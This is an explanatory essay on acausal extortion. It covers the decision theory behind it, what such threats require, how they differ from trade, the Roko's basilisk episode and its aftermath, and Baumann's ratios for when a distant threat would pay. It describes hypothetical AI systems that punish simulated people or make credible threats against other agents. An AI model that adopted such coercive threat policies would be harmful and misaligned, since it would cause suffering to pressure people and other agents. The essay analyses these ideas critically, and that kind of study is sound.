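# Is acausal extortion credible enough to justify funding research on it?

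## What is acausal extortion?

Acausal extortion is a threat between two agents that never interact. The extorter intends to harm something the target cares about unless the target behaves in a certain way. The target can learn of the threat only by working out what an agent like the extorter would do. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose, and specifically to work on agents that can predict each other. Writers also call it "acausal blackmail" or an "acausal threat". The examples are hypothetical. The best known is Roko's basilisk, in which a future AI punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to build it.

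### From an ordinary threat to an acausal one

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann starts with an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each and care only about how much money they end up with. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
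|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Bob is sure that Alice will press the button, he is better off paying. But once he has refused, pressing it would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing, so Bob has some reason to doubt that she would. Carrying out the harm after a refusal is called follow-through, and whether the threat works depends largely on whether the target expects it. Alice also has to guess whether Bob will refuse, because, as Baumann notes, a threatener who predicts a refusal has no reason to threaten.

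Ordinary extorters can make their threats believable by carrying out part of the threat or by building a reputation for ruthlessness that will help them against later victims. Baumann points out that demonstrating commitment gets hard when the extorter can only act in the distant future, after the conflict is over. It is even harder for an extorter who has no contact with the victim.

Suppose that Alice and Bob live in regions of the universe so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Alice can't tell Bob about the button, so he has to work out the threat himself by reasoning about what agents like Alice do. Bob can't send her money, so he has to do something where he lives that she values, such as spending some of his resources on her aims. Her button can't reach his account, so she has to threaten something within her reach that he cares about from afar. If he minds suffering wherever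 it occurs, she could threaten to create beings that suffer. Alice also can't check whether Bob gave in, so she has to rely on her prediction of what he chose.

*Acausal trade*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, says that it is quite common to care about things one can never interact with, as Bob does, though it may sound odd. It is harder to accept that prediction could replace both a message stating the terms and a receipt confirming that they were met.

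### Influence without a signal

The usual argument that acausal extortion could work begins with a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms who cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The twins know that they reason in the same way and will therefore make the same choice, although neither has any causal effect on the other.

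This is acausal influence: one agent's choice bears on another's without any signal passing, because each predicts the other or both reason alike.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, produces the same effect through prediction. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The agent's choice can't change what is in the box, but agents who take only the opaque box nearly always get the million, while those who take both nearly always get just $1,000.

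Two programs' outputs can be logically linked even if the programs are not exact copies. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies programs named FairBot, which search for a proof that their opponent will cooperate and cooperate if they find one. Two FairBots with different search limits can run on separate computers. Each proves that the other will cooperate before the other has printed its answer, and then cooperates. The two outputs have no causal link, but it would be a logical contradiction for a FairBot to cooperate while its opponent defects.

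The prediction doesn't have to be perfect, either. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent who takes the match into account can then expect 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. With the dollar payoffs above, a match of just over 50.05% would be enough, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. So a weak correlation can matter if the stakes are uneven enough, which is relevant to distant agents because they can't count on being anything like copies of each other.

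### What the decision theories advise

People disagree about whether a rational agent should take any of this into account. Under causal decision theory, one should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome, so the agent defects against her copy and takes both boxes. Let p be her probability that the copy cooperates, or that the opaque box is full. Her act has no effect on p. Cooperating (or taking one box) is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and defecting (or taking both) is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. She walks away with $1,000 against her copy, and usually with $1,000 from the boxes. Many decision theorists accept this result and reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. An agent of this kind looks hard to extort from another universe, since nothing she pays can cause the extorter to hold back. (She might reconsider if she suspected that she was herself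 a simulation in the extorter's hands, because then her act would have effects.)

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will go. Taking one box makes it 99% likely that the box is full, so the expected payoff is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. Cooperating is also good news, because it suggests that the copy will cooperate too. Critics complain that such an agent seeks good news when she should be improving the world. Their usual example is an imaginary disease in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an evidential decision theorist gives up smoking to avoid the bad news, even though this does nothing to protect her from cancer. Defenders have versions of the theory that avoid this result, but they are more complicated.

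Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither causes the other's answer. The agent cooperates with her twin, because the same procedure is at work in both rooms, and takes one box, because the predictor has in effect run the procedure already. But she smokes, because a lesion doesn't compute anything about her choice. The theory is neater than either rival, but it requires the agent to ask what would follow if her procedure gave an output that, as a matter of logic, it doesn't give. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning. Other philosophers reject the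 theory's verdicts. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, calls the theory's recommendations "insane" in cases that include blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma with a twin.

An updateless agent goes a step further and follows the policy that looked best from its starting beliefs, even after learning facts that make the policy costly in the case at hand. A policy here is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might face. Derek Parfit's hitchhiker shows the difference. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the man gains nothing by paying, so a causal decision theorist wouldn't pay, and neither would an evidential one. The driver can tell, and leaves them both in the desert. An updateless man pays,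 because "pay on arrival" was the better policy from the start, and so he gets his ride. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their own theory that selects policies as well, so the two labels overlap.)

Carrying out a threat is like paying the driver. The extorter gives something up when it can no longer gain from doing so, which makes sense only as part of a policy that was useful earlier because it was predicted. Baumann suggests that pure causal decision theorists might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat for this reason. An updateless extorter might be able to, but an updateless target might refuse to give in even when giving in looks less harmful. Which of these policies prevails is a hard problem.

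### What such a threat requires

With these pieces in place, one can list what has to be true before distant Alice can extort anything from distant Bob.

1. Bob can predict Alice's policy. He has to work out what she would do if he gave in and what she would do if he refused. If he has never thought about agents like Alice, she has no hold on him.
2. Alice can predict Bob's policy. Otherwise she can't make the harm depend on his choice, and harm that arrives regardless gives him no reason to comply.
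3. Alice can harm something Bob values. Since she can't touch Bob, this has to be something in her own region, and he has to care about it at that distance.
4. Bob expects follow-through. A threat that he takes for a bluff is worth nothing to her.
5. Bob knows what she demands. Possible extorters may want all sorts of incompatible things, and he has to identify this one's wishes without being able to ask.

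If any of these conditions fails, so does the threat. Each can also be met only weakly. Bob may assign a small probability to Alice's existence, and she may predict him only a little better than chance. Even when all five are met, whether the threat is worth making depends on how much Alice would lose by carrying out the harm and how often her targets give in. The wiki entry on acausal trade also requires that the weaker party be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger, which seems to apply to extortion too.

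### Telling extortion from trade

Acausal trade relies on the same kind of prediction, but it is an exchange in which each agent does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will reciprocate. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question from a LessWrong user, describes acausal extortion as applying a negative incentive to an agent that is modelling the extorter. Either side of a trade could try to cheat at the last moment, but the standard answer is that a good enough predictor would have foreseen this and withheld its own half of the deal. An extorter has the same problem if it is tempted not to carry out a threat because doing so would leave it worse off, since a good predictor would foresee that too.

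*"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) defines acausal trade as a deal between agents who can't interact causally. It calls the trade "fully" acausal only if the agents never interact, as with a copy in another universe. A copy in the next room doesn't qualify, because it will interact with the agent after both have chosen. The distinction matters for threats because agents who meet later can pay, check on and punish each other in ordinary ways.

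An interaction usually counts as extortion when it leaves the target worse off than if the other agent did not exist or ignored the target. Bob would have had $10,000 if Alice had ignored him, but now he gets $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses and she follows through, so this is extortion. A trading partner would leave him with more than $10,000.

The test is harder to apply than it looks. Baumann observes that the payoffs of extortion match those of ordinary bargaining, since in both cases the parties do better by agreeing than by letting the worst happen. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes two players who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. A player who would find anything under $80 unbearable will probably get $80. That seems close to blackmail, but it is unclear how it differs from asking for $50, or from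 a barista refusing to sell a latte for less than $3.95. Judged by the baseline, even the player who insists on $80 is only bargaining hard, because the other player gets $20 and would have had nothing alone, though some people will think that verdict is wrong.

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, by Anderson, says that most work on coercion since Nozick's 1969 essay has compared the victim's situation with some baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, contrasts two baselines. Nozick compares a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. Harry Frankfurt objects that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, yet is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt therefore compares the proposal with the situation without the proposer's own contribution.

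Agents who never meet have no normal course of dealings, so something like Frankfurt's version is the natural choice for acausal cases. It is still ambiguous, because comparing the target's situation with one where the other agent did not exist can give a different answer from comparing it with one where that agent ignored the target. For example, a distant agent might be planning, for its own reasons, to fill its region with something Bob hates, but be willing to stop if Bob did something in return. The proposal looks like extortion because Bob is worse off than if the agent did not exist, but it also looks like trade because he may be better off accepting than if the agent had ignored him. An extorter could exploit this ambiguity by changing its own goals so that it would have done the harm anyway.

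Another test is which reputation the target would like to have. Bob wants Alice to think that he never pays, whereas a shopper is glad if shops know that he buys things. This test reflects why the label matters, since an agent that hopes to refuse extortion and still profit from trade has to tell the two apart. But the difficulty remains, because the player facing the $80 demand would also like a reputation for refusing it, so the test classifies the hard bargainer as an extorter.

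### Why people who study suffering care about threats

Much of the interest in acausal extortion comes from people who work on s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity, researches how to reduce s-risks from advanced AI, and much of its work concerns conflict between powerful AI systems. Baumann classes threats as "agential" s-risks because agents who carry them out could do harm on a very large scale.

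An extorter chooses a harm that the target wants to avoid. If the target's strongest wish is to prevent suffering, the obvious threat is to cause it, and an extorter with enough resources could threaten a lot of it. The main danger is that Alice expects Bob to comply, he refuses, and she carries out the threat, causing astronomical harm. If Bob complies, the loss is whatever Alice demanded, and if she expects him to refuse and makes no threat, there is no loss.

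AI is relevant because future systems may be much better than people at predicting one another and at making binding commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes commitment devices as a natural way for AI agents to earn trust, but warns that an agent able to make credible commitments may also be able to make credible threats. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* also singles out AIs capable of credible commitments when discussing catastrophic conflict. Both works deal mostly with agents that can interact, and it is much less certain that the same concern applies to agents that can't.

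The first question is whether acausal threats are credible, meaning that a capable agent would make them and carry them out, and that some target would give way. The second is whether they are credible enough to justify funding research. Credibility alone doesn't settle the second question, because even a small chance of enormous harm might be worth some study, and study might do nothing to reduce a real danger. Some money already depends on the answer. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) asked donors for $400,000 towards its plans for 2026, which are mostly for other work but include hiring a coordinator whose duties cover "the acausal safety research community".

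## What was Roko's basilisk, and how did it affect the subject?

Most people who have heard of acausal extortion probably met it as Roko's basilisk, an argument that a LessWrong user called Roko posted on 23 July 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post within hours and banned the topic for about five years, and the ban made the argument famous. Outsiders have since tended to judge the whole subject by this example. That is unfortunate, because the example depends on several premises that the general idea doesn't need, and because much of what people repeat about the episode is wrong.

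### The argument

In 2010 Roko was an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's plan there was to work out how to build a superintelligent AI that would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Roko thought he had found a flaw in the plan. His post is heavy with local jargon, but RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, reproduces the central passage in its article *Roko's basilisk*, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

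1. Suppose that all goes well and humanity builds such an AI. It is very powerful, and it wants what is good for people.
2. People would have been better off if the AI had arrived sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and war and hunger go on in the meantime.
3. Some people alive in 2010 knew about existential risks (risks that could wipe out humanity) and could have given more money to reduce them.
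4. The AI can't send anything back to 2010. But if those people can predict that it will punish anyone who knew and held back, they have a reason to give more. An AI that takes such predictions into account might therefore commit itself to punishing them.
5. Many of the people concerned will be dead by then, so the AI would punish simulations of them. The threat works only on someone who minds what happens to a simulated copy.
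6. The punishment would be unfair, but a utilitarian, who adds up benefits and harms across everyone, might accept it for the sake of the lives saved. Roko called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

The AI might punish anyone who knew about the risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income. Roko pictured a future that would be pleasant for people who had ignored the problem and hellish for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help. He also thought the AI would be more likely to punish people who had considered this very possibility, since the incentive could influence them. If he was right, reading the post made people worse off. A commenter compared it to the "basilisk" in a 1988 story by David Langford, an image that destroys the mind of anyone who looks at it, and the idea became known as Roko's basilisk.

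This is an unusual case of acausal extortion because a donor in 2010 could help bring the AI about, whereas Alice and Bob, in their distant regions of the universe, can't affect each other at all. In Roko's case, only the threat has to work through prediction. The demand is also especially easy to guess, since an AI of this kind would obviously want people to help build it. But the argument needs a particular plan for AI, a harsh version of utilitarianism and a particular view of how one should feel about copies of oneself. Rejecting all three answers Roko's argument but leaves open whether two AIs could extort each other.

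Roko drew two conclusions. The first was that worried donors could escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give away any winnings. He relied on the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which some version of the donor would win in some branch of the universe, and he thought that should count as doing their part. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". His second conclusion was that the institute should change its design to "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", so he was arguing against building the AI he described.

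Roko wasn't the first to think along these lines. Stuart Armstrong had written about "acausal blackmail" on LessWrong that March, presenting it as a consequence of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's predecessor to functional decision theory. Roko also reported that someone at the institute had already worried about this kind of punishment to the point of having nightmares.

### The deletion and the ban

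Most commenters rejected the argument, usually arguing that an AI that already exists would gain nothing by torturing people over past decisions. One said that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates rather than more donations. Roko agreed and said he was on the mob's side. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* gives more weight to commenters who complained that merely reading the post had made them more likely to be punished. But it also says that the comments contained extensive refutations, so probably some readers were frightened while others explained why they shouldn't be.

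Yudkowsky replied angrily, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He made two claims that are in some tension. The first was that the problem has an obvious solution, which is to take part in acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. The second was that people should never think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to carry out their threats, because nothing else could give them one. He said he was banning the post to spare readers nightmares and to avoid supplying that motive. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try it knew the necessary detail, and wasn't sure that he did either.

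Within four hours he had removed the post and the whole discussion. His notice said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which he thought was enough reason to remove it even if every worry in it turned out to be false.

Roko deleted the rest of his posts and left the site. A few months later he wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He still thought the danger had a probability of about 1 in 500. By 2020 he was comparing his argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should worship God because the possible reward or punishment is so large. The standard objection to the wager is that for every god that punishes people who don't serve it, one can imagine another that punishes those who do. Roko now thought the same objection, applied to AIs, defeated the basilisk.

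Moderators kept removing comments about the basilisk for years. One user protested by threatening to make a global catastrophe slightly more likely every time a moderator censored a post, by e-mailing right-wing bloggers in ways that might help harmful regulation pass. Yudkowsky didn't give in. The more serious harm was to frightened readers, who lost access to the many counterarguments in the deleted threads. Distressed LessWrong readers who couldn't discuss the idea there began e-mailing RationalWiki's editors, who say this is why they wrote a separate article about it. Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit about two and a half years after the original post. LessWrong lifted its ban in October 2015 and put up its own wiki page on the affair.

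### What Yudkowsky said later

Yudkowsky later called the removal "a huge mistake". On Reddit, he wrote that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, and that he had been shocked that someone would publish an idea they believed would get its readers tortured. He put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero, and denied ever having said otherwise. He said that if he had expected a design to do that, he would have built a different AI.

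On this account, he had feared that some unknown variant of the argument might work. Nobody stood to gain from hearing any of the variants, so he saw no reason to leave the post up, however small the chance of harm. He treated the argument as an information hazard (true information whose spread can cause harm) without having decided that it was true.

His 2010 comment is partly consistent with this account. He wrote about superintelligences in general, and he doubted that anyone could put themselves in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had done something that potentially gave superintelligences an increased motive "to do extremely evil things", and he never said that Roko's own scenario was wrong about friendly AI. A reader in 2010 could easily have thought he believed the scenario. He later conceded this, saying that he should have made the difference clear and had wrongly assumed it was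 obvious.

### Who believed it?

Other LessWrong users promptly rejected the main points of Roko's post, as Rob Bensinger noted on the site in 2015. He was trying to correct the most common error about the episode, which is to treat the ban as proof that LessWrong accepted the argument. Anyone with a few points of reputation could publish there, he wrote, so the post's appearance showed only that Roko had written it. Bensinger blamed much of the later mythology on the ban, which stopped users from explaining what they thought while outsiders pieced the story together from rumours and fragments of old threads.

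Bensinger also pointed out that Roko had argued against building this kind of AI, on the grounds that it would torture non-donors. Many accounts instead say that people used the basilisk to frighten others into giving money for AI research. Bensinger complained that these accounts never named anyone who had used the argument to raise funds, and that later articles repeated the claim from earlier ones. He was defending LessWrong on its own site, which calls for some caution, but Roko's post and comments support him on what Roko argued.

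His claim that few people believed it is harder to check, because for years nobody asked them. The organiser of the site's annual survey left the question out one year to avoid "beating a dead basilisk", though one user protested that he wanted figures to show critics. The first good numbers come from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which also covered people who had moved on to other sites.

| Question in the 2016 survey | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
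|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%): yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%): yes, but only because I worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%): yes, but only because I worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |

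Even the 5% may be too high, because some people will say yes to almost anything in a survey, and eight of the 75 had also said that they didn't know what the basilisk was. It could also be too low, because respondents chose whether to take part, and people badly upset by the idea may have left the community or skipped the questions. The bottom row is the relevant one for ongoing concern, and its figure is much lower than the middle row's. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes the middle row as evidence of ongoing concern, but that question was about whether people had *ever* felt anxious.

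Asked a further question about the longest time they had spent worrying, 13 of 1,518 respondents said a month or more. These answers are noisy, since only 47% said they had spent no time worrying, although 79% had just said they had never felt any anxiety. Still, they suggest that lasting distress was rare among people who took the survey.

Some people took the idea seriously, including the person with nightmares and, for a while, Roko himself. Michael Anissimov, formerly MIRI's advocacy director, said in 2013 that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, reported that only a few people on the site seemed to take it very seriously, which fits the figures.

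MIRI has been accused of profiting from the basilisk. In the survey, people who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. The survey's organiser thought this was because anyone capable of worrying about the basilisk was probably worried about AI in general. That seems right to me, though the survey data can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that worry about the basilisk itself led people to donate. The respondents who called the argument correct gave about 5% of the money, roughly their share of the sample.

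### How the press and scholars told it

Press interest grew while the ban was still in force. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate ran David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach correctly explained that the threat is supposed to work only on people who have committed to timeless decision theory, and that Yudkowsky had suppressed the idea because he thought it dangerous, not because he expected such an AI to exist. But he wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed all the premises, without showing how many, and repeated a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism".

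The organiser of the 2016 survey checked that remark against the data. Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but the increase was much larger among people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Later coverage often had little to do with the argument. The singer Grimes put a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a music video in 2015, and in 2018 Elon Musk contacted her after thinking of the same pun, which led to a romance and more articles explaining the basilisk. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* reasonably connects the basilisk to Newcomb's problem, but says the paradox depends on whether the player believes the predictor is infallible. The problem only needs a predictor that does somewhat better than chance. A reader who learns the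 subject this way will think it requires a nearly impossible predictor.

The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) described the idea as basically a meme for mocking LessWrong, or tech enthusiasts more broadly, but said it was unclear how seriously anyone had taken it.

Scholars have mostly studied the basilisk as a kind of religion. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats it as implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who may not think of themselves as religious. Like a god, the basilisk is an all-powerful being that judges people after death by whether they served it, and it spares those who never heard of it. RationalWiki makes the same comparison as a joke, advising readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer".

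This may well explain why the story spread and why it frightens people, but it doesn't show whether the argument is sound. An argument can resemble a doctrine of hell and still need an answer. The comparison also fits the popular version better than Roko's own, because he wanted people to prevent the god from existing. LessWrong had deleted Roko's post, which left its critics to preserve it. Singler's references include RationalWiki's copy, along with the Slate article.

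### The reports about the Zizians

The basilisk returned to the news in 2025 in connection with the Zizians, a small group around Jack LaSota, known as Ziz. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*, from January 2026, calls the group "cultlike" and links it to six deaths since 2022, including that of a US Border Patrol agent. It describes the members as sharing radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence, but doesn't mention the basilisk.

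The link comes from the New York Times, which reported in 2025 that LaSota had been preoccupied with the idea. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she persisted in trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people who don't try hard enough. But it is still recognisably a fear of acausal punishment, and evidence that such a fear took hold of at least one person.

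It isn't evidence that the fear led to any of the deaths. In January 2026 LaSota was awaiting trial in Maryland on trespassing, weapons and drug charges, and faced a separate federal charge of being an armed fugitive. None of those charges depends on what she believed about AI. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to LessWrong, told the Times that the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody already goes part of the way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. If she is right, the basilisk may have been one of several frightening ideas.

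### What the episode did to the subject

One plausible effect is that ridicule kept competent people away. There is decent evidence of the ridicule. A LessWrong user who read Reddit discussions that linked to the site found that people mentioned the basilisk far more than he had expected and widely mocked it. Another user thought it worked much better as a slur than the older jokes about freezing heads. In the 2016 survey, 253 of 1,509 respondents said thought experiments like the basilisk are socially dangerous because they make everybody involved look foolish, more than chose any other kind of danger on the list.

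There is much less evidence that anyone stayed away as a result. One survey respondent complained that a fixation on how ridiculous the basilisk is had stopped most people, in and outside LessWrong, from thinking about more plausible ideas based on acausal trade. The user who had read the Reddit threads guessed that the episode had made LessWrong less useful to MIRI as a source of recruits. Both are insiders' opinions. Nobody seems to have counted the decision theorists or computer scientists who looked at the topic and decided it would be bad for their careers, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Strange ideas also attract some people, so any loss of conventional researchers may have come with a gain of unconventional ones, which isn't obviously a good exchange for a subject that needs careful criticism.

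Mockery has also done subtler harm by letting people dismiss the basilisk without considering whether acausal extortion could work in other cases. One LessWrong commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was still "pretty worried" about what happens once advanced AIs exist, because the reasons for dismissing the human case may not carry over.

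Secrecy, by contrast, made the idea look weightier than it was. The evidence for this is also anecdotal, but it is more direct, because people described the effect on themselves or on others they had spoken to. One LessWrong user said that he would probably never have heard of the basilisk if somebody hadn't pointed out that it was missing from the site's survey. Another reported that people had described it to him as a "fascinating secret". A third, a regular user, wondered whether Yudkowsky thought the idea was both correct and unavoidable, since "that would explain things". Bensinger later had to correct the same inference among outsiders.

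Yudkowsky's caution also made his own case harder to assess. In 2014 he described some of the obstacles he thought such a threat would face, but said there were others he wouldn't discuss, in case his reasoning had a flaw that somebody could repair. Readers have to take those other obstacles on trust, which a frightened reader is unlikely to do. Any unpublished research on the subject raises the same problem.

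The basilisk episode shows that angrily deleting a post in public is a bad way to suppress an idea on a forum full of people who enjoy puzzles. But this one case doesn't show that suppressing dangerous ideas usually backfires because, as another commenter observed, nobody hears about the attempts that succeed.

LessWrong's moderators report that about once a month they still see a new user who is worried about the basilisk or some other form of acausal extortion. According to one moderator, explaining why the threat fails tends not to help, because the user replies with a special case that the explanation didn't cover. He thinks many of these users are stuck in a loop of anxiety that more analysis makes worse, and he recommends sleep, exercise, friends and, if necessary, a therapist. He says he hasn't seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, so he doesn't know what works, though RationalWiki's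 *Roko's basilisk* reports that some people have worked through it and calmed down.

A dozen or so people a year is a small number, but it is a moderator's impression and leaves out anyone who worries without posting. The same moderator says he knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and get on with their lives, so interest in the subject doesn't usually come with the distress.

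## When would a distant agent gain by making such a threat?

Most commenters who rejected Roko's argument said that an AI would gain nothing by punishing people for the past. The same doubt applies to any distant extorter. Testing it requires working out how much the extorter would gain from a threat, how much she would lose, and how often each would happen.

### Baumann's three ratios

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* compares three outcomes in the example of Alice, Bob and the button. In outcome a, the target gives in. In outcome b, nothing happens, either because the extorter makes no threat or because she doesn't carry it out. In outcome c, the target refuses and the extorter carries out the threat. The outcomes are worth a₁ = 11,000, b₁ = 10,000 and c₁ = 9,500 to Alice, the extorter, and a₂ = 9,000, b₂ = 10,000 and c₂ = 0 to Bob, the target. Baumann builds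 three ratios from these numbers.

| Ratio | Definition | What it compares | Alice and Bob | Favours the extorter when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | (a₁ − b₁) / (b₁ − c₁) | Her gain from compliance with her cost of follow-through | 1,000 / 500 = 2 | above 1 |
| r₂ | (b₂ − a₂) / (a₂ − c₂) | His loss from paying with the further loss he avoids by paying | 1,000 / 9,000 ≈ 0.11 | below 1 |
| t | (b₂ − c₂) / (b₁ − c₁) | The harm to him with the cost to her | 10,000 / 500 = 20 | above 1 |

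The thresholds are rules of thumb, and Baumann thinks a single unfavourable ratio is enough to make extortion infeasible. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, r₁ would fall to 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, r₂ would rise to 9, and Bob would lose little more by refusing than by paying. During the Cold War each superpower could do the other enormous harm, so t was large, but neither could sensibly demand money by threatening to drop a bomb, because the prospect of retaliation made r₁ tiny.

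Two of the ratios give probability thresholds. If Alice always follows through, she gains on average when the chance of compliance is above 1/(1 + r₁). If Bob only compares expected payoffs, he pays when he thinks the chance of follow-through is above r₂/(1 + r₂). Here the thresholds are one third and one tenth. A ratio of 1 would put either threshold at one half, so Baumann's rules for r₁ and r₂ amount to requiring that a threat still work at even odds.

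The ratio t is less reliable. If Alice receives exactly what Bob pays, t adds no information. The demand exceeds her cost when r₁ is above 1, and the harm is more than twice the demand when r₂ is below 1, so t must be above 2 when both conditions hold. It could matter between distant agents, since what Bob gives up may be worth much more or less to Alice. But t is then hard to determine, because it divides his loss by hers and their utilities have no common unit. (In r₁ and r₂, each agent's payoffs are divided only by that agent's own payoffs, so the units cancel.) The problem isn't visible in the example because both losses are given in dollars.

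The lack of contact mainly affects r₁, which it can raise or lower. Alice may value whatever Bob can do in his own region less than money, but she has no police to fear and Bob can't come after her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* shows how much retaliation can matter by giving Bob his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, following through costs her $2,500 in all. That cuts r₁ from 2 to 0.4, so she needs 71% of targets to comply instead of a third. A distant Bob could retaliate only by harming something in his own region that Alice cares about, and this would deter her only if she predicted it, so he would face all the difficulties of an acausal extorter.

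Distance can also hide what Bob cares about, in which case Alice may choose a threat that hardly bothers him. That lowers t and raises r₂. (Baumann writes that hiding one's values lowers r₂, but by his own definition it goes up.)

### How many targets have to comply?

Suppose, using made-up figures, that Alice gains $1,000 from each target who complies and spends $500 punishing each one who doesn't. If a share p of them comply, her average gain per target is 1,000p − 500(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only if p is above one third.

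This assumes that everyone has heard the threat. A distant extorter can't send one, and most possible targets will never have thought about her. Suppose only 1% notice the threat and all of them comply. If Alice can't tell who noticed, she has to punish the other 99%, because if she spared everyone who did nothing, targets who noticed could refuse without being punished. For every 100 targets, she collects $1,000 once and carries out the harm 99 times, so she gains only if each punishment costs her less than about $10. At $500 each, she would lose $48,500.

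She does much better if she can tell who noticed the threat and punishes only those who noticed and refused. She then uses no resources on people who never thought of her, and the threshold returns to one third, but of those who noticed. However, ignorance and refusal look the same to her unless she knows how each target reasoned, because in both cases the target does nothing for her.

Baumann leaves out the cost of making a threat for simplicity. That is reasonable when the extorter can write a letter, but a distant extorter has to model its targets in that much detail, which could be its largest cost. Alice has to model all 100 targets to find the one who noticed. If he always complies, modelling has to cost less than $10 a target for Alice to gain, and if he complies half the time, it has to cost less than $2.50. Being able to single out the refusers therefore removes the $10 limit on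 the cost of punishing but puts the same limit on the cost of modelling.

Alice might get below that limit by modelling kinds of target instead of individuals. If a million agents reason in nearly the same way, one model covers them all, and she could use very few resources per target. This is probably the extorter's best option, and it works better in a larger universe.

A large universe would also help her with another problem: she doesn't know whether Bob exists. She gains only if there is a Bob to comply, but if she predicts that an agent like Bob would refuse, her policy commits her to spending the $500 whether he exists or not. Suppose she gives him a 10% chance of existing. Each prediction of compliance is then worth only $100 to her, so she must predict compliance more than 83% of the time to profit. If nearly every kind of agent exists somewhere, this reduction in her expected gain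 largely disappears.

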